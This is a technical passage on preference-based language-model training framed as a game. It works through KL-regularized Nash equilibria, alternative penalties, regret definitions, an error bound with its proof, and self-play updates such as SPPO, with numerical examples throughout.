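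Both proofs are about probability distributions, not network weights. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective isn't convex in the weights, so training may fail to find the equilibrium without further assumptions.

### Solving for the equilibrium under a KL penalty

Let ψ(π) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) and let π be the equilibrium policy. Since π is a best response to itself, it is the choice of σ that maximizes

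Σₐ σ(a) · P(a ≻ π) − (1/η) · Σₐ σ(a) · log[σ(a)/π_ref(a)].

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the payoff. The derivative with respect to σ(a) must therefore be the same for every response:

P(a ≻ π) − (1/η) · (log[σ(a)/π_ref(a)] + 1) = constant.

Solving for σ(a) and setting σ = π gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η · P(a ≻ π)).

This is the formula for the optimal policy in reward learning, except that the reward is the response's win rate against the policy itself. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so in general we have to solve it numerically.

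For the cyclic example at η = 1, the solution is about (0.64, 0.24, 0.12). To check it, compute the win rates of A, B and C against this mixture, which are 0.553, 0.277 and 0.671. The right-hand side is then

- A: 0.6 · e^0.553 = 1.043
- B: 0.3 · e^0.277 = 0.396
- C: 0.1 · e^0.671 = 0.196

Dividing by the total of 1.63 returns the same three probabilities. The next table shows how the equilibrium changes with η, and how often the most successful opponent wins against it when we ignore the penalties:

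| η | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 52% |
| No penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

As the penalty weakens and the equilibrium moves from the reference to the even split, A's share first rises and then falls. It rises because A beats B, and B is more common than C in the reference. It falls once the penalty is weak enough for C to grow and push A's share back down.

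More surprisingly, the last column shows that the equilibrium policy is easier to beat than the reference at η = 1 and η = 5. An opponent who always answers C wins 67% of the time, but the penalty for doing so exceeds the gain. A regularized equilibrium is therefore "unbeatable" only if the penalties count toward the payoff.

We can bound how much an opponent wins by. No policy earns more than one half against the equilibrium policy π, so for every π′

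P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ (1/η) · [ψ(π′) − ψ(π)].

Suppose the reference gives a certain kind of response one time in 1,000, and an opponent gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference. The opponent's KL divergence from the reference is log 1,000, or about 6.9. At η = 50, its win rate against the equilibrium policy is at most 50% plus 6.9/50, or about 64%. At η = 5, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

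Computing the solution also gets harder as η grows. At η = 1, one can insert a guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and converge in a few rounds. At η = 5, the guesses circle the solution without converging unless each step moves only part of the way toward the new value. Lee and colleagues saw the same instability in their simulations and handled it by raising η gradually and damping each step.

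### The difference from maximizing a reward

Without a penalty, the game and reward maximization agree when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. With a KL penalty, they don't. With only two responses, the equation for the equilibrium has a closed form. Let p be the probability that the better response beats the worse one. Whatever the policy, the better response's win rate against it is higher by p − 1/2, so

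π(better)/π(worse) = [π_ref(better)/π_ref(worse)] · exp(η · (p − 1/2)).

Reward maximization uses the reward gap in place of p − 1/2. Suppose the gap is 4, the reference gives both responses equally often, and η = 1. Reward maximization multiplies the odds of the better response by e^4 = 54.6, so it gives that response 98% of the time. A gap of 4 corresponds to p = 0.98, so the game multiplies the same odds by only e^0.48 = 1.62, and its equilibrium policy gives the better response 62% of the time.

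A larger reward gap would barely raise the equilibrium share, because p can't exceed 1 and the share can't exceed 62.2% at this η. This limit helps if the scores are unreliable. A reward model that wrongly rates one response 20 points above another multiplies its odds by 485 million at η = 1. An error in a preference model has a much smaller effect, because differences in win rates change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^η, or 2.7.

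The same value of η therefore sets a different penalty strength in the two objectives. The game would need η = 8.3 to match the reward method's 98% in this example. To match the reward method at other reward gaps, it would need η = 4.3 for a gap of 1 and η = 20 for a gap of 10. Because no single conversion factor fits all pairs of responses, comparing the two methods at equal η would mostly compare a weak penalty with a strong one.

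The difference comes from measuring the payoff in win probabilities. With log-odds instead, as in the previous section's variant, Bradley–Terry preferences lead to the same policy as reward maximization at the same η.

### Players who make mistakes

Economists study an equilibrium of this form called the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Its players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes it as accounting for imperfect knowledge of the payoffs by adding random noise to them.

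Suppose a player computes η · P(a ≻ π) for every response, adds an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution to each, and picks the response with the highest total. The Gumbel distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, and it has the convenient property that the player then picks a with probability

exp(η · P(a ≻ π)) / Σ_b exp(η · P(b ≻ π)).

In a quantal response equilibrium, these probabilities equal the policy π. The formula is the KL solution for a uniform reference policy. For any other reference, the KL solution adds log π_ref(a) to each total, so the players still choose noisily but also favor responses that are more likely under the reference.

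*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) notes that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game and is the Nash equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus in the payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games it is also unique, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) restates that it gives every action a positive probability and is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

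The mathematics is the same, but η describes how precisely people respond to payoffs in McKelvey and Palfrey's theory, whereas in preference tuning the developer sets it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, mentions both modeling human behavior and designing algorithms that converge to one equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) designed such an algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, and also applied it to small versions of board games with hidden moves.

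### Penalties other than KL

The uniqueness proof works for any strongly convex penalty, and researchers have proposed several. The table gives each penalty's formula for K possible responses, the constant 1/β, and the benefit that Lee and colleagues report from earlier work. The benefit for KL is the one described at the start of this section.

| Penalty | ψ(π) | 1/β | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
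| Reverse KL | Σₐ π(a) · log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] | 1 | Stays near the reference |
| Negative Shannon entropy | Σₐ π(a) · log π(a) | 1 | More exploration |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, index 2 | Σₐ π(a)² − 1 | 2/K | Sparse policies |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σₐ π(a)²/π_ref(a) − 1 | 2 | Less over-optimization |
| Mixture of reverse KLs | Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ) | 1 | More diversity, less bias |

"Reverse KL" is the divergence used so far. Its constant follows from Pinsker's inequality, KL(p ‖ q) ≥ ‖p − q‖₁²/2. In the last row, the πᵢ are reference policies and the weights wᵢ sum to 1.

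Shannon entropy regularization uses no reference model. It pulls the policy toward giving every possible response equally often, which makes sense for a game with a few moves but not for whole texts, most of which are gibberish. The resulting equilibrium also depends on how many ways there are to word an answer. If A and B tie, each gets probability one-half. If we add a paraphrase of B that ties with both, the two versions of B together get two-thirds. With a KL penalty, the two versions share the probability that the reference model gives to B's answer, and the total doesn't change.

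Tsallis entropy of index q is (1 − Σₐ π(a)^q)/(q − 1), which approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. With index 2, a policy can drop a response completely because the penalty's slope at zero probability is finite. In the example of two responses with p = 0.98, the worse one disappears once η reaches 4.15, whereas a KL penalty with a uniform reference still gives it 12% at that point. The weakness of index 2 is that its guaranteed curvature is only 2/K, where K is the number of possible texts. K is so large that this curvature is practically zero, which makes any guarantees that depend on it, including those about learning speed, practically useless.

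The chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more than KL does. Suppose a policy raises one response from 0.1% to 50% and keeps the others in proportion. The KL penalty is 2.8, but the chi-squared penalty is 249. At the equilibrium with the chi-squared penalty, a response's probability can be at most 1 + η/2 times its reference probability, while with KL the limit is e^η times. For η = 10, these limits are 6 and about 22,000. The tighter limit can reduce over-optimization, where a policy exploits errors in the preference model on responses the data barely cover, but it also limits rare responses that are truly excellent.

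A weighted average of KL penalties to several reference policies equals a single KL penalty to a combined reference, plus a constant that cancels between the players. The combined reference is the weighted geometric mean of the individual references, rescaled to sum to one. It gives relatively high probability to responses that are fairly likely under every reference, and zero probability to any response that has zero probability under even one of them.

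Tang and colleagues tested some of these choices on language models by adding penalties to SPPO, a self-play method that has no penalty for leaving the reference. With tuned penalties, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for a 7B Mistral model, from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8B Llama model, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a 2B Gemma model.

The type of penalty also mattered. On the Mistral and Llama models, reverse KL raised the raw win rate, while a stronger forward KL penalty shortened the responses. Forward KL swaps the two policies in the formula, so it becomes large when the new policy rarely produces responses that the reference often produces. Combining the two penalties gave the largest improvement on Mistral. These results support using a penalty in self-play, but they don't show that one formula is best, since the effects differ by measure and by model.

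### Keeping the reference's faults

A penalty for moving away from the reference preserves some of the reference's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 80% of the time and invents a source the other 20%, and everyone prefers the correct answer. By the formula for two responses, the KL equilibrium invents a source 13% of the time at η = 1, 2.0% at η = 5 and 0.17% at η = 10, and the rate stays above zero at every finite η.

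Missing abilities are harder to fix. If the reference gives the correct answer once in 1,000 tries, the equilibrium gives it 0.16% of the time at η = 1 and 13% at η = 10. Reaching 50% takes η = 13.8, even though nobody prefers the wrong answer. If the reference never gives the correct answer, no value of η will help, because the KL penalty for giving it is infinite.

A developer could raise η, but this also weakens the protection against errors in the preference model. Another option is to make each round's equilibrium the reference for the next round. With two responses, five such rounds at η = 1 have exactly the same effect as one round at η = 5. Each round may change the policy only a little, but over several rounds the policy can drift as far from the original model as it would with a weak penalty.

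Using several reference models can help when their faults differ. If one model invents a source 20% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, their equally weighted geometric mean invents one 1.6% of the time, before people's preferences have any effect. If both models invent a source 20% of the time, the mean's rate is also 20%.

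## How does an error in the estimated preferences affect the policy?

The learner fits a matrix Θ̂ to noisy comparisons and computes the regularized equilibrium as if Θ̂ were correct, so the resulting policy π̂ is the equilibrium of a slightly wrong game. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the true game, π̂ falls short of the equilibrium by at most a constant times the square of the error in Θ̂, so halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. Earlier proofs of this kind needed the formula for the equilibrium under a KL penalty, but this one works for any strongly convex penalty.

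### The dual gap

To measure how far a policy is from equilibrium, match it against the opponent that is worst for it. The dual gap is

DGap(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of J_η(π, π′),

where J_η is the regularized payoff from the previous section, averaged over prompts. An opponent can always copy π and hold it to one half, so the gap is never negative. It is zero exactly when no opponent does better than a copy, which means that π is the symmetric equilibrium.

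In the cyclic example with a KL penalty and η = 5, suppose the reference policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its worst opponent uses probabilities 0.76, 0.08 and 0.16. That opponent wins 56.8% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.028, so the reference policy has a dual gap of 0.039. A policy that always answers C has a gap of 0.66, which is above one half because the policy's own penalty makes its payoff negative.

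Ye and colleagues use the same standard when the payoff includes a KL penalty. They call a policy approximately optimal if its regularized payoff against every competitor is at least one half minus a small tolerance.

### Four kinds of regret

A learner changes its policies from round to round, and its regret adds up the shortfalls. Let π̂¹ₜ and π̂²ₜ be the policies of the first and second player in round t. Lee and colleagues distinguish four definitions, which differ in whose policies count and in whether the policy used for comparison can change between rounds:

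| Regret | Policies that count | Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-Nash | Both players' | Fixed | max over π, π′ of Σₜ [J_η(π, π̂²ₜ) − J_η(π̂¹ₜ, π′)] |
| Average-best-response | Both players' | Best in each round | Σₜ max over π, π′ of [J_η(π, π̂²ₜ) − J_η(π̂¹ₜ, π′)] |
| Max-Nash | First player's | Fixed | max over π of Σₜ [1/2 − J_η(π̂¹ₜ, π)] |
| Max-best-response | First player's | Best in each round | Σₜ max over π of [1/2 − J_η(π̂¹ₜ, π)] |

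The regret in the last row is the sum of the first player's dual gaps. Lee and colleagues use it for their results and call it max-regret for short. "Max" refers to the first player, who tries to maximize the payoff.

Regret measured against a fixed opponent can stay low even when the policy is poor in every round. Suppose there is no penalty and the first player in the cyclic example repeatedly answers A, B and C in successive rounds. Over each three-round cycle, every fixed opponent wins exactly half the time, so the max-Nash regret returns to zero. But in every round some opponent would have won 93% of the time, so the max-best-response regret grows by 0.43 per round.

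The average-best-response regret is the sum of both players' dual gaps, so it is twice the max-regret if they always use the same policy. The average-Nash regret goes back to work by Freund and Schapire on repeated games in 1999. Lee and colleagues identify it with the regret in contextual dueling bandits. If both players face the same comparison policy π, each round contributes

J_η(π, π̂¹ₜ) + J_η(π, π̂²ₜ) − 1,

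which measures how much better π does than the two policies that produced the responses.

### What max-regret leaves out

The second player's policies don't appear in the max-regret. If the first player uses the equilibrium policy in every round and the second gives an empty response to every prompt, the max-regret is zero. The average-best-response regret would include the second policy's gap in each round.

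Lee and colleagues justify the omission on the grounds that only the first player's policy is used after training. During training, the second player can therefore give unusual responses to make the comparisons more informative. This is reasonable when paid annotators read the responses. But when a chatbot's own users read them, half of the responses come from the second policy, and a bound on max-regret doesn't limit how bad those responses are, because it covers only the policy being learned.

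### From many rounds to one policy

Developers usually want one good policy at the end of training. A standard argument, called online-to-batch conversion, obtains it from a bound on regret. Let π̄ be the average of the first player's policies over T rounds. To sample from it, pick one of the T policies at random and draw a response from that policy. For any fixed opponent π′,

J_η(π̄, π′) ≥ (1/T) · Σₜ J_η(π̂¹ₜ, π′).

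The win rate of π̄ is the average of the T win rates, because win rates are linear in the policy. Its penalty is at most the average of the T penalties, because the penalty is convex. Subtracting both sides from one half and choosing the opponent that is worst for π̄ gives

DGap(π̄) ≤ (max-Nash regret)/T ≤ (max-regret)/T.

A max-regret of 50 after 10,000 rounds therefore guarantees a policy with a gap of at most 0.005. Lee and colleagues' result has an extra factor of 2 because they measure the difference between the two players' payoffs, J_η(π, π̄) − J_η(π̄, π), which is twice the shortfall from one half.

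Storing thousands of versions of a language model would be impractical. With a bound on the max-regret, we can keep only the policy from one randomly chosen round, because its expected gap is the max-regret divided by T. A bound on the max-Nash regret doesn't justify this. In the example with the rotating answers, the average policy is the equilibrium, but each individual policy has a gap of 0.43.

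### A small error with and without a penalty

The simplest case has one prompt and two responses, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Suppose A's true score against B is 0.1, so A wins 52.5% of the time. If the learner underestimates this score by about 0.1, its estimate can fall just below zero, which puts B narrowly ahead.

Without a penalty, the estimated equilibrium always answers B. An opponent who always answers A wins 52.5% of the time, so the dual gap is 0.025. If the true score is 0.01 and the estimate is again just below zero, the error is 10 times smaller and so is the gap, at 0.0025.

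If we add a KL penalty with η = 5 and a reference that gives both responses equally often, the estimated equilibrium also gives them almost equally often, because the estimated advantage of B is tiny. The worst opponent raises the probability of A to only 53%, since raising it further would increase the penalty by more than the win rate. It wins 50.08% of the time, and the penalty cancels half of that advantage. The gap is 0.00039 for an error of 0.1 and 0.0000039 for an error of 0.01, so reducing the error by a factor of 10 now reduces the gap by a factor of 100.

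### The theorem

Write E = Θ⋆ − Θ̂ for the difference between the true and the estimated matrix. The true score of response a against response b differs from the estimated one by

e(a, b) = φ(x, a)ᵀ E φ(x, b).

Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the size of this error is at most ‖Eφ(x, a)‖ for any b, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. Let ε be the root mean square of ‖Eφ(x, a)‖ over prompts x and responses a drawn from the learned policy π̂. Then ε is roughly the largest error, over all b, in the score of a typical response from π̂, and it can't exceed the largest singular value of E.

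The theorem of Lee and colleagues gives two bounds, and the smaller one applies:

DGap(π̂) ≤ L_μ · (2L_μηβ + 1) · ε²,

DGap(π̂) ≤ L_μ · (ε + ε²/2).

L_μ bounds the slope and curvature of the link function and equals 1/4 for the logistic link. The penalty ψ is 1/β-strongly convex, with β = 1 for KL. The estimate Θ̂ can come from any method as long as Θ̂ is skew-symmetric, and π̂ must be the exact symmetric equilibrium for Θ̂.

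### Proof

The following steps apply to one prompt. The averages over prompts come at the end.

**The estimated game has the value one half.** Because Θ̂ is skew-symmetric, its predicted win rates for the two orders of a pair sum to one, so the argument in the section on the Nash equilibrium also applies to the estimated game. The estimated payoff Ĵ_η therefore satisfies Ĵ_η(π̂, π′) ≥ 1/2 for every opponent π′.

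Let π̃ be the worst opponent of π̂ in the true game, and let X be the dual gap of π̂. Then

X = 1/2 − J_η(π̂, π̃) ≤ Ĵ_η(π̂, π̃) − J_η(π̂, π̃).

**The penalties cancel.** Both payoffs on the right involve the same two policies and therefore the same two penalties. Only the win rates remain:

X ≤ P̂(π̂ ≻ π̃) − P(π̂ ≻ π̃).

Even without the penalty, the gap is at most the amount by which the estimate overrates π̂ against its worst opponent. The slope of the link is at most L_μ, so by the mean value theorem, an error of e in a score changes the win probability by at most L_μ|e|. Therefore X ≤ L_μ · ε, which is slightly better than the second bound in the theorem. The published derivation of that bound assumes that the distance between two policies is at most 1, but the ℓ1 distance can be as large as 2, so the direct argument is safer.

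**A Taylor expansion separates the error from its square.** Let s be the true score of a against b, so that s − e is the estimated score. Taylor's theorem gives

μ(s − e) − μ(s) = −μ′(s) · e + ½ · μ″(z) · e²

for some z between s − e and s. The curvature μ″ is at most L_μ in size. Averaging over a from π̂ and b from π̃ gives

X ≤ −avg[μ′(s) · e] + (L_μ/2) · ε².

The last term already has the right size. The term linear in e is the obstacle, because it appears to be as large as L_μ · ε.

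**The first-order term vanishes when both players use the same policy.** Write f(a, b) = μ′(s) · e for the quantity inside the average. Swapping a and b changes the sign of e, because E is a difference of two skew-symmetric matrices. It also changes the sign of the score s, but the slope μ′(s) stays the same, because differentiating μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1 gives μ′(z) = μ′(−z). Therefore f(b, a) = −f(a, b).

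If both responses came from π̂, the pair (a, b) would be as likely as (b, a), and their contributions would cancel. The average of f would be zero, however wrong the estimate is. The opponent actually uses π̃, so only the difference between the two policies matters:

avg[f] = Σₐ π̂(a) · Σ_b [π̃(b) − π̂(b)] · f(a, b).

Since |f(a, b)| ≤ L_μ‖Eφ(x, a)‖, the absolute value of the average is at most L_μ · ε · D, where D = ‖π̂ − π̃‖₁ is the distance between the policies. An error in the estimate can therefore hurt π̂ to first order only if the worst opponent plays quite differently from π̂.

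**A distant opponent implies a large gap.** Fix the first player's policy at π̂ and let F(π′) = J_η(π̂, π′) be its payoff as a function of the opponent's policy. The win rate is linear in π′ and the penalty adds (1/η) · ψ(π′), so F is 1/(ηβ)-strongly convex. Consider an opponent who plays π̂ with a small probability α and π̃ otherwise. Strong convexity gives

F(απ̂ + (1 − α)π̃) ≤ αF(π̂) + (1 − α)F(π̃) − α(1 − α)D²/(2ηβ).

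The left side is at least F(π̃), because π̃ minimizes F. Move F(π̃) to the other side, divide by α and let α go to zero. Since F(π̂) = 1/2, the result is

X = F(π̂) − F(π̃) ≥ D²/(2ηβ).

Lee and colleagues state this lemma with D instead of D² in the main text, but they prove it with D² in the appendix, and the rest of the argument depends on the square. The proof doesn't differentiate the penalty, so it also holds for penalties with kinks or with infinite slope at zero probability.

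**The gap limits itself.** The last inequality says that D ≤ √(2ηβX). Inserting this into the earlier bound gives

X ≤ L_μ · ε · √(2ηβX) + (L_μ/2) · ε².

The gap now appears on both sides. With the logistic link, β = 1, η = 5 and ε = 0.1, the inequality reads

X ≤ 0.079 · √X + 0.00125.

The gap can't be 0.02, because the right side would then be only 0.0124, and it can't be 0.0124 either, because the right side would then be 0.0101. Repeating this step lowers the limit on the gap to 0.0086, where the two sides are equal.

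To get a formula, use the fact that uv ≤ u²/2 + v²/2 for any two numbers, with u = L_μ · ε · √(2ηβ) and v = √X:

X ≤ L_μ²ηβε² + X/2 + (L_μ/2) · ε².

Subtracting X/2 and doubling gives X ≤ L_μ · (2L_μηβ + 1) · ε², as claimed. For the numbers above, the bound is 0.00875, slightly more than the exact solution of 0.0086.

With several prompts, the worst-case opponent can choose its best reply to each prompt separately, so the overall gap is the average of the gaps on the individual prompts. Averaging the bounds on those gaps finishes the proof.

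### What the bounds are worth

For η = 5, the two-response example compares with the bounds as follows:

| Error | Gap without penalty | Bound ignoring the penalty | Gap with KL | Bound using the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.00039 | 0.00875 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0000039 | 0.0000875 |

The example nearly reaches the bound that ignores the penalty, so no proof could give a much tighter bound when there is no penalty. The bound that uses the penalty correctly predicts how the gap shrinks as the error decreases, but it is 22 times the actual gap here.

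The estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons, so the squared bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.001 at η = 5, the error must be at most 0.034 with the squared bound and 0.004 without it. Reaching the smaller error requires roughly 70 times as many comparisons. Lee and colleagues use this advantage to bound the max-regret.

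The advantage depends on the strength of the penalty:

| η | Bound for an error of 0.1 | Bound for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00375 | 0.0000375 |
| 5 | 0.00875 | 0.0000875 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.00065 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.0063 |
| Ignoring the penalty | 0.026 | 0.0025 |

With the logistic link, the squared bound is smaller when ε is below 2/(ηβ + 1). The error must therefore be below 0.33 at η = 5, but below 0.004 at η = 500. When the penalty is very weak (large η), the squared bound helps only after the learner has estimated the preferences precisely.

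The bound depends on η and β only through their product, so changing the type of penalty has the same effect as changing its weight. The chi-squared penalty has β = 1/2, so its bound at η = 5 equals the KL bound at η = 2.5. For the Tsallis entropy of index 2, β is half the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses, its bound at η = 5 equals the KL bound at η = 2,500. A bound that ignores the penalty is then tighter unless the error is below 0.0008.

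The theorem also assumes that ε is small on the learned policy's own responses. If π̂ often gives responses that are rare in the training data, ε can be large, which makes the bound of little use.

### A version for other preference models

The proof uses the bilinear form less than it seems to, and one can skip the Taylor expansion entirely. Let

g(a, b) = P̂(a ≻ b | x) − P(a ≻ b | x)

be the error in the predicted win probability. The predictions for the two orders sum to one, and so do the true probabilities, so g(b, a) = −g(a, b). The average of g is therefore zero when both responses come from π̂, and the same steps as before give X ≤ δ · D. Here δ is the average, over the responses of π̂, of the largest error in a response's win probability against any other response. Combining this with D ≤ √(2ηβX) yields

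X ≤ 2ηβ · δ².

With the logistic link, δ is at most ε/4, so for η = 5 and ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.00625, below the theorem's 0.00875.

This version holds for a table of win rates or a neural network such as the General Preference Model, provided that the estimated probabilities for the two orders of a pair always sum to one. It doesn't require the true preferences to follow the bilinear model. The bilinear model is useful for making the error small in the first place, because responses share features and a comparison of one pair therefore also tells the learner something about others.

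### What goes wrong without each assumption

The inequality X ≥ D²/(2ηβ) requires strong convexity. Without it, the worst opponent can be far from π̂ even when the gap is small. In the two-response example without a penalty, π̂ always answers B and its worst opponent always answers A, so their distance is 2, the largest possible value, although the gap is only 0.025. The first-order term then remains, and the gap is proportional to the error rather than to its square.

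The proof uses skew-symmetry to establish the value of the estimated game and to cancel the first-order term. Both steps can fail if the estimate depends on the order of the responses. Suppose all responses are truly tied, but the estimated model adds 0.1 to the score of whichever response comes first. The estimated game then has a value of 0.525 for the first player. The estimated win rate of π̂ against itself is also 0.525 instead of 0.5, so the errors no longer cancel. If the model subtracts 0.1 instead, the value drops to 0.475 and the first inequality of the proof no longer holds.

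In this example, π̂ is still the true equilibrium even though a step in the proof fails. The bias is the same for all responses, so it gives the first player no reason to prefer any of them.

### Earlier proofs and the KL formula

A KL penalty gives a squared bound only if the proof uses the curvature that the penalty adds. Ye and colleagues (2024) studied the game with a KL penalty using a pessimistic offline method, which lowered its payoff estimates where data were scarce. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) explain why this approach gives a slower rate. If the lowered estimate is never above the true payoff, only one estimation error remains in the gap. That error enters to the first power, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

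Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, bound the same dual gap by a squared error. Under a KL penalty, the best response multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(η · win rate) and rescales them. The paper uses this formula to show that the payoff lost by playing a wrong policy is at most η times an average squared difference of win rates. The formula also implies that every candidate policy gives each response a probability between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference's. The paper then uses these limits to bound errors on the responses of several unknown policies in terms of errors on the reference's responses, where the learner has data.

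The replacement multiplies Wu and colleagues' regret bound by e^η, which is 148 at η = 5 and about 5 · 10²¹ at η = 50. The squared bound of Lee and colleagues grows only in proportion to η, and their other bound doesn't depend on η. To handle missing data, Wu and colleagues use the limits on probabilities to ensure that the reference's responses are informative enough, whereas Lee and colleagues have to assume separately that the data cover the feature space.

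The Tsallis and chi-squared penalties don't provide such limits, because they let an equilibrium policy give a response zero probability. The proof by Lee and colleagues doesn't require these limits.

*Beyond Pessimism* also gives a squared bound without lowering the estimates, for policies learned from a fixed dataset. It starts from an exact identity. Under a KL penalty, a player who uses σ when the best response is σ† loses exactly

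(1/η) · KL(σ ‖ σ†).

In a symmetric game, the dual gap of π̂ is therefore (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃). Strong convexity gives only the inequality X ≥ D²/(2η), but in the two-response example both sides round to 0.00039. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same identity for games with several steps, summing one KL term per step.

The proof in *Beyond Pessimism* then bounds each KL divergence by half the squared difference of the exponents in the KL formula. Each player's shortfall is therefore at most (2η + 10η³) times the squared error in the payoffs, or 1,260 times at η = 5. The version above for general preference models has a factor of only 2η, or 10, but the two factors multiply different errors. In *Beyond Pessimism*, the errors are for match-ups in which one player uses the true equilibrium policy, so the data don't need to cover whatever the learned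 policy produces. This is an advantage when the learner can't collect more data.

One part of that proof shows, without using the KL formula, that the estimated and true equilibria differ by at most 2η times the payoff error. It uses only strong convexity and a skew-symmetric matrix that combines both players' payoffs. This matrix exists for every two-player zero-sum game, including games where the players have different options or payoffs. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches to cover fixed datasets with penalties other than KL.

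*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) proves that a KL penalty also gives the 1/n rate for Nash equilibria of general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. It attributes this rate to the players choosing independently of each other. For coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players, it proves only the slower rate of 1/√n.

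## How is the equilibrium computed for a language model, and what do the experiments show?

The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes that the learner can compute the exact equilibrium of the estimated game. This is easy with a few dozen responses, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, too many for any solver to list. Algorithms for language models instead repeatedly sample some responses, compare them, and adjust the network slightly. They differ mainly in the opponent they use and in how they keep the policy from cycling.

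### One update of self-play

Suppose the current policy is πₜ and there is no penalty for leaving the reference. Jumping straight to a best response leads to the endless chase from C to B to A. A more cautious learner looks for a policy that does well against πₜ while staying close to it:

maximize over σ: γ · P(σ ≻ πₜ) − KL(σ ‖ πₜ).

The step size γ sets how far the policy may move. This is the same kind of problem as finding a best response under a KL penalty, with πₜ as the reference, so the solution has the same form:

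πₜ₊₁(a) = πₜ(a) · exp(γ · P(a ≻ πₜ)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response's probability grows or shrinks according to its win rate against the current policy. Game theorists call this the multiplicative-weights update, and it is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that limit each step with a measure of distance such as KL.

In the cyclic example, start from probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for A, B and C and let γ be 2. B has by far the lowest win rate against this policy, so the first update lowers B to 19% and raises A to 69% and C to 12%. Further updates give the following:

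| Updates | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 63% |
| 7 | 10% | 9% | 82% | 81% |
| 14 | 6% | 90% | 4% | 87% |
| 18 | 64% | 36% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Average of the first 18 policies | 26% | 40% | 34% | 53% |

After 18 updates, the policy has circled the even split once and is farther from it than at the start. The average of these policies is much harder to beat than any policy shown above it.

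### Why the policy circles and its average converges

Let π⋆ be the even split, which ties with every policy. Taking logarithms in the update and averaging them over π⋆ gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) = log Zₜ − γ/2.

Zₜ is the average of exp(γ · P(a ≻ πₜ)) over responses from πₜ. Their average win rate against πₜ is one half, because the policy ties with itself. The exponential function is convex, so Zₜ is at least exp(γ/2) and the right-hand side can't be negative. Each update therefore leaves the policy at least as far from the equilibrium as before. A smaller γ slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

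The average behaves differently because its win rates depend on the sum of all updates. Let π̄ be the average of the first T policies. Adding up the logarithms of T updates gives

log[π_{T+1}(a)/π₁(a)] = γ · T · P(a ≻ π̄) − Σₜ log Zₜ.

The left side is at most log(1/π₁(a)), since no probability exceeds one. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits log Zₜ to γ/2 + γ²/8. Rearranging gives

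P(a ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π₁(a))/(γT) + γ/8.

No response can keep beating the average policy, because its probability would have to grow past one. With the same starting policy, γ = 0.04 and 10,000 updates, no opponent can beat the average policy more than 51.1% of the time. With the best choice of γ, halving an opponent's remaining advantage takes four times as many updates.

Storing every version of a language model is impractical, so researchers look for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

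A KL penalty can provide this. Applied to the regularized game, mirror descent becomes

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a)^(1−γ/η) · π_ref(a)^(γ/η) · exp(γ · P(a ≻ πₜ)).

If πₜ stops changing, this reduces to the equation for the KL equilibrium. The pull toward the reference overcomes the outward spiral only if it is strong enough for the step size. Suppose the reference is the even split. With γ = 1, each update near the equilibrium shrinks the distance to it by about 16% at η = 5 and increases that distance by about 1% at η = 50. At η = 50, the policy converges only if γ is below about 0.64.

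### Turning the update into a training loss

The update requires the win rate of every response and the sum Zₜ. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) estimates the win rates by comparing samples from πₜ with each other, and turns the update into a regression problem. Training minimizes

(log[π_θ(a)/πₜ(a)] − γ · [P̂(a ≻ πₜ) − 1/2])²,

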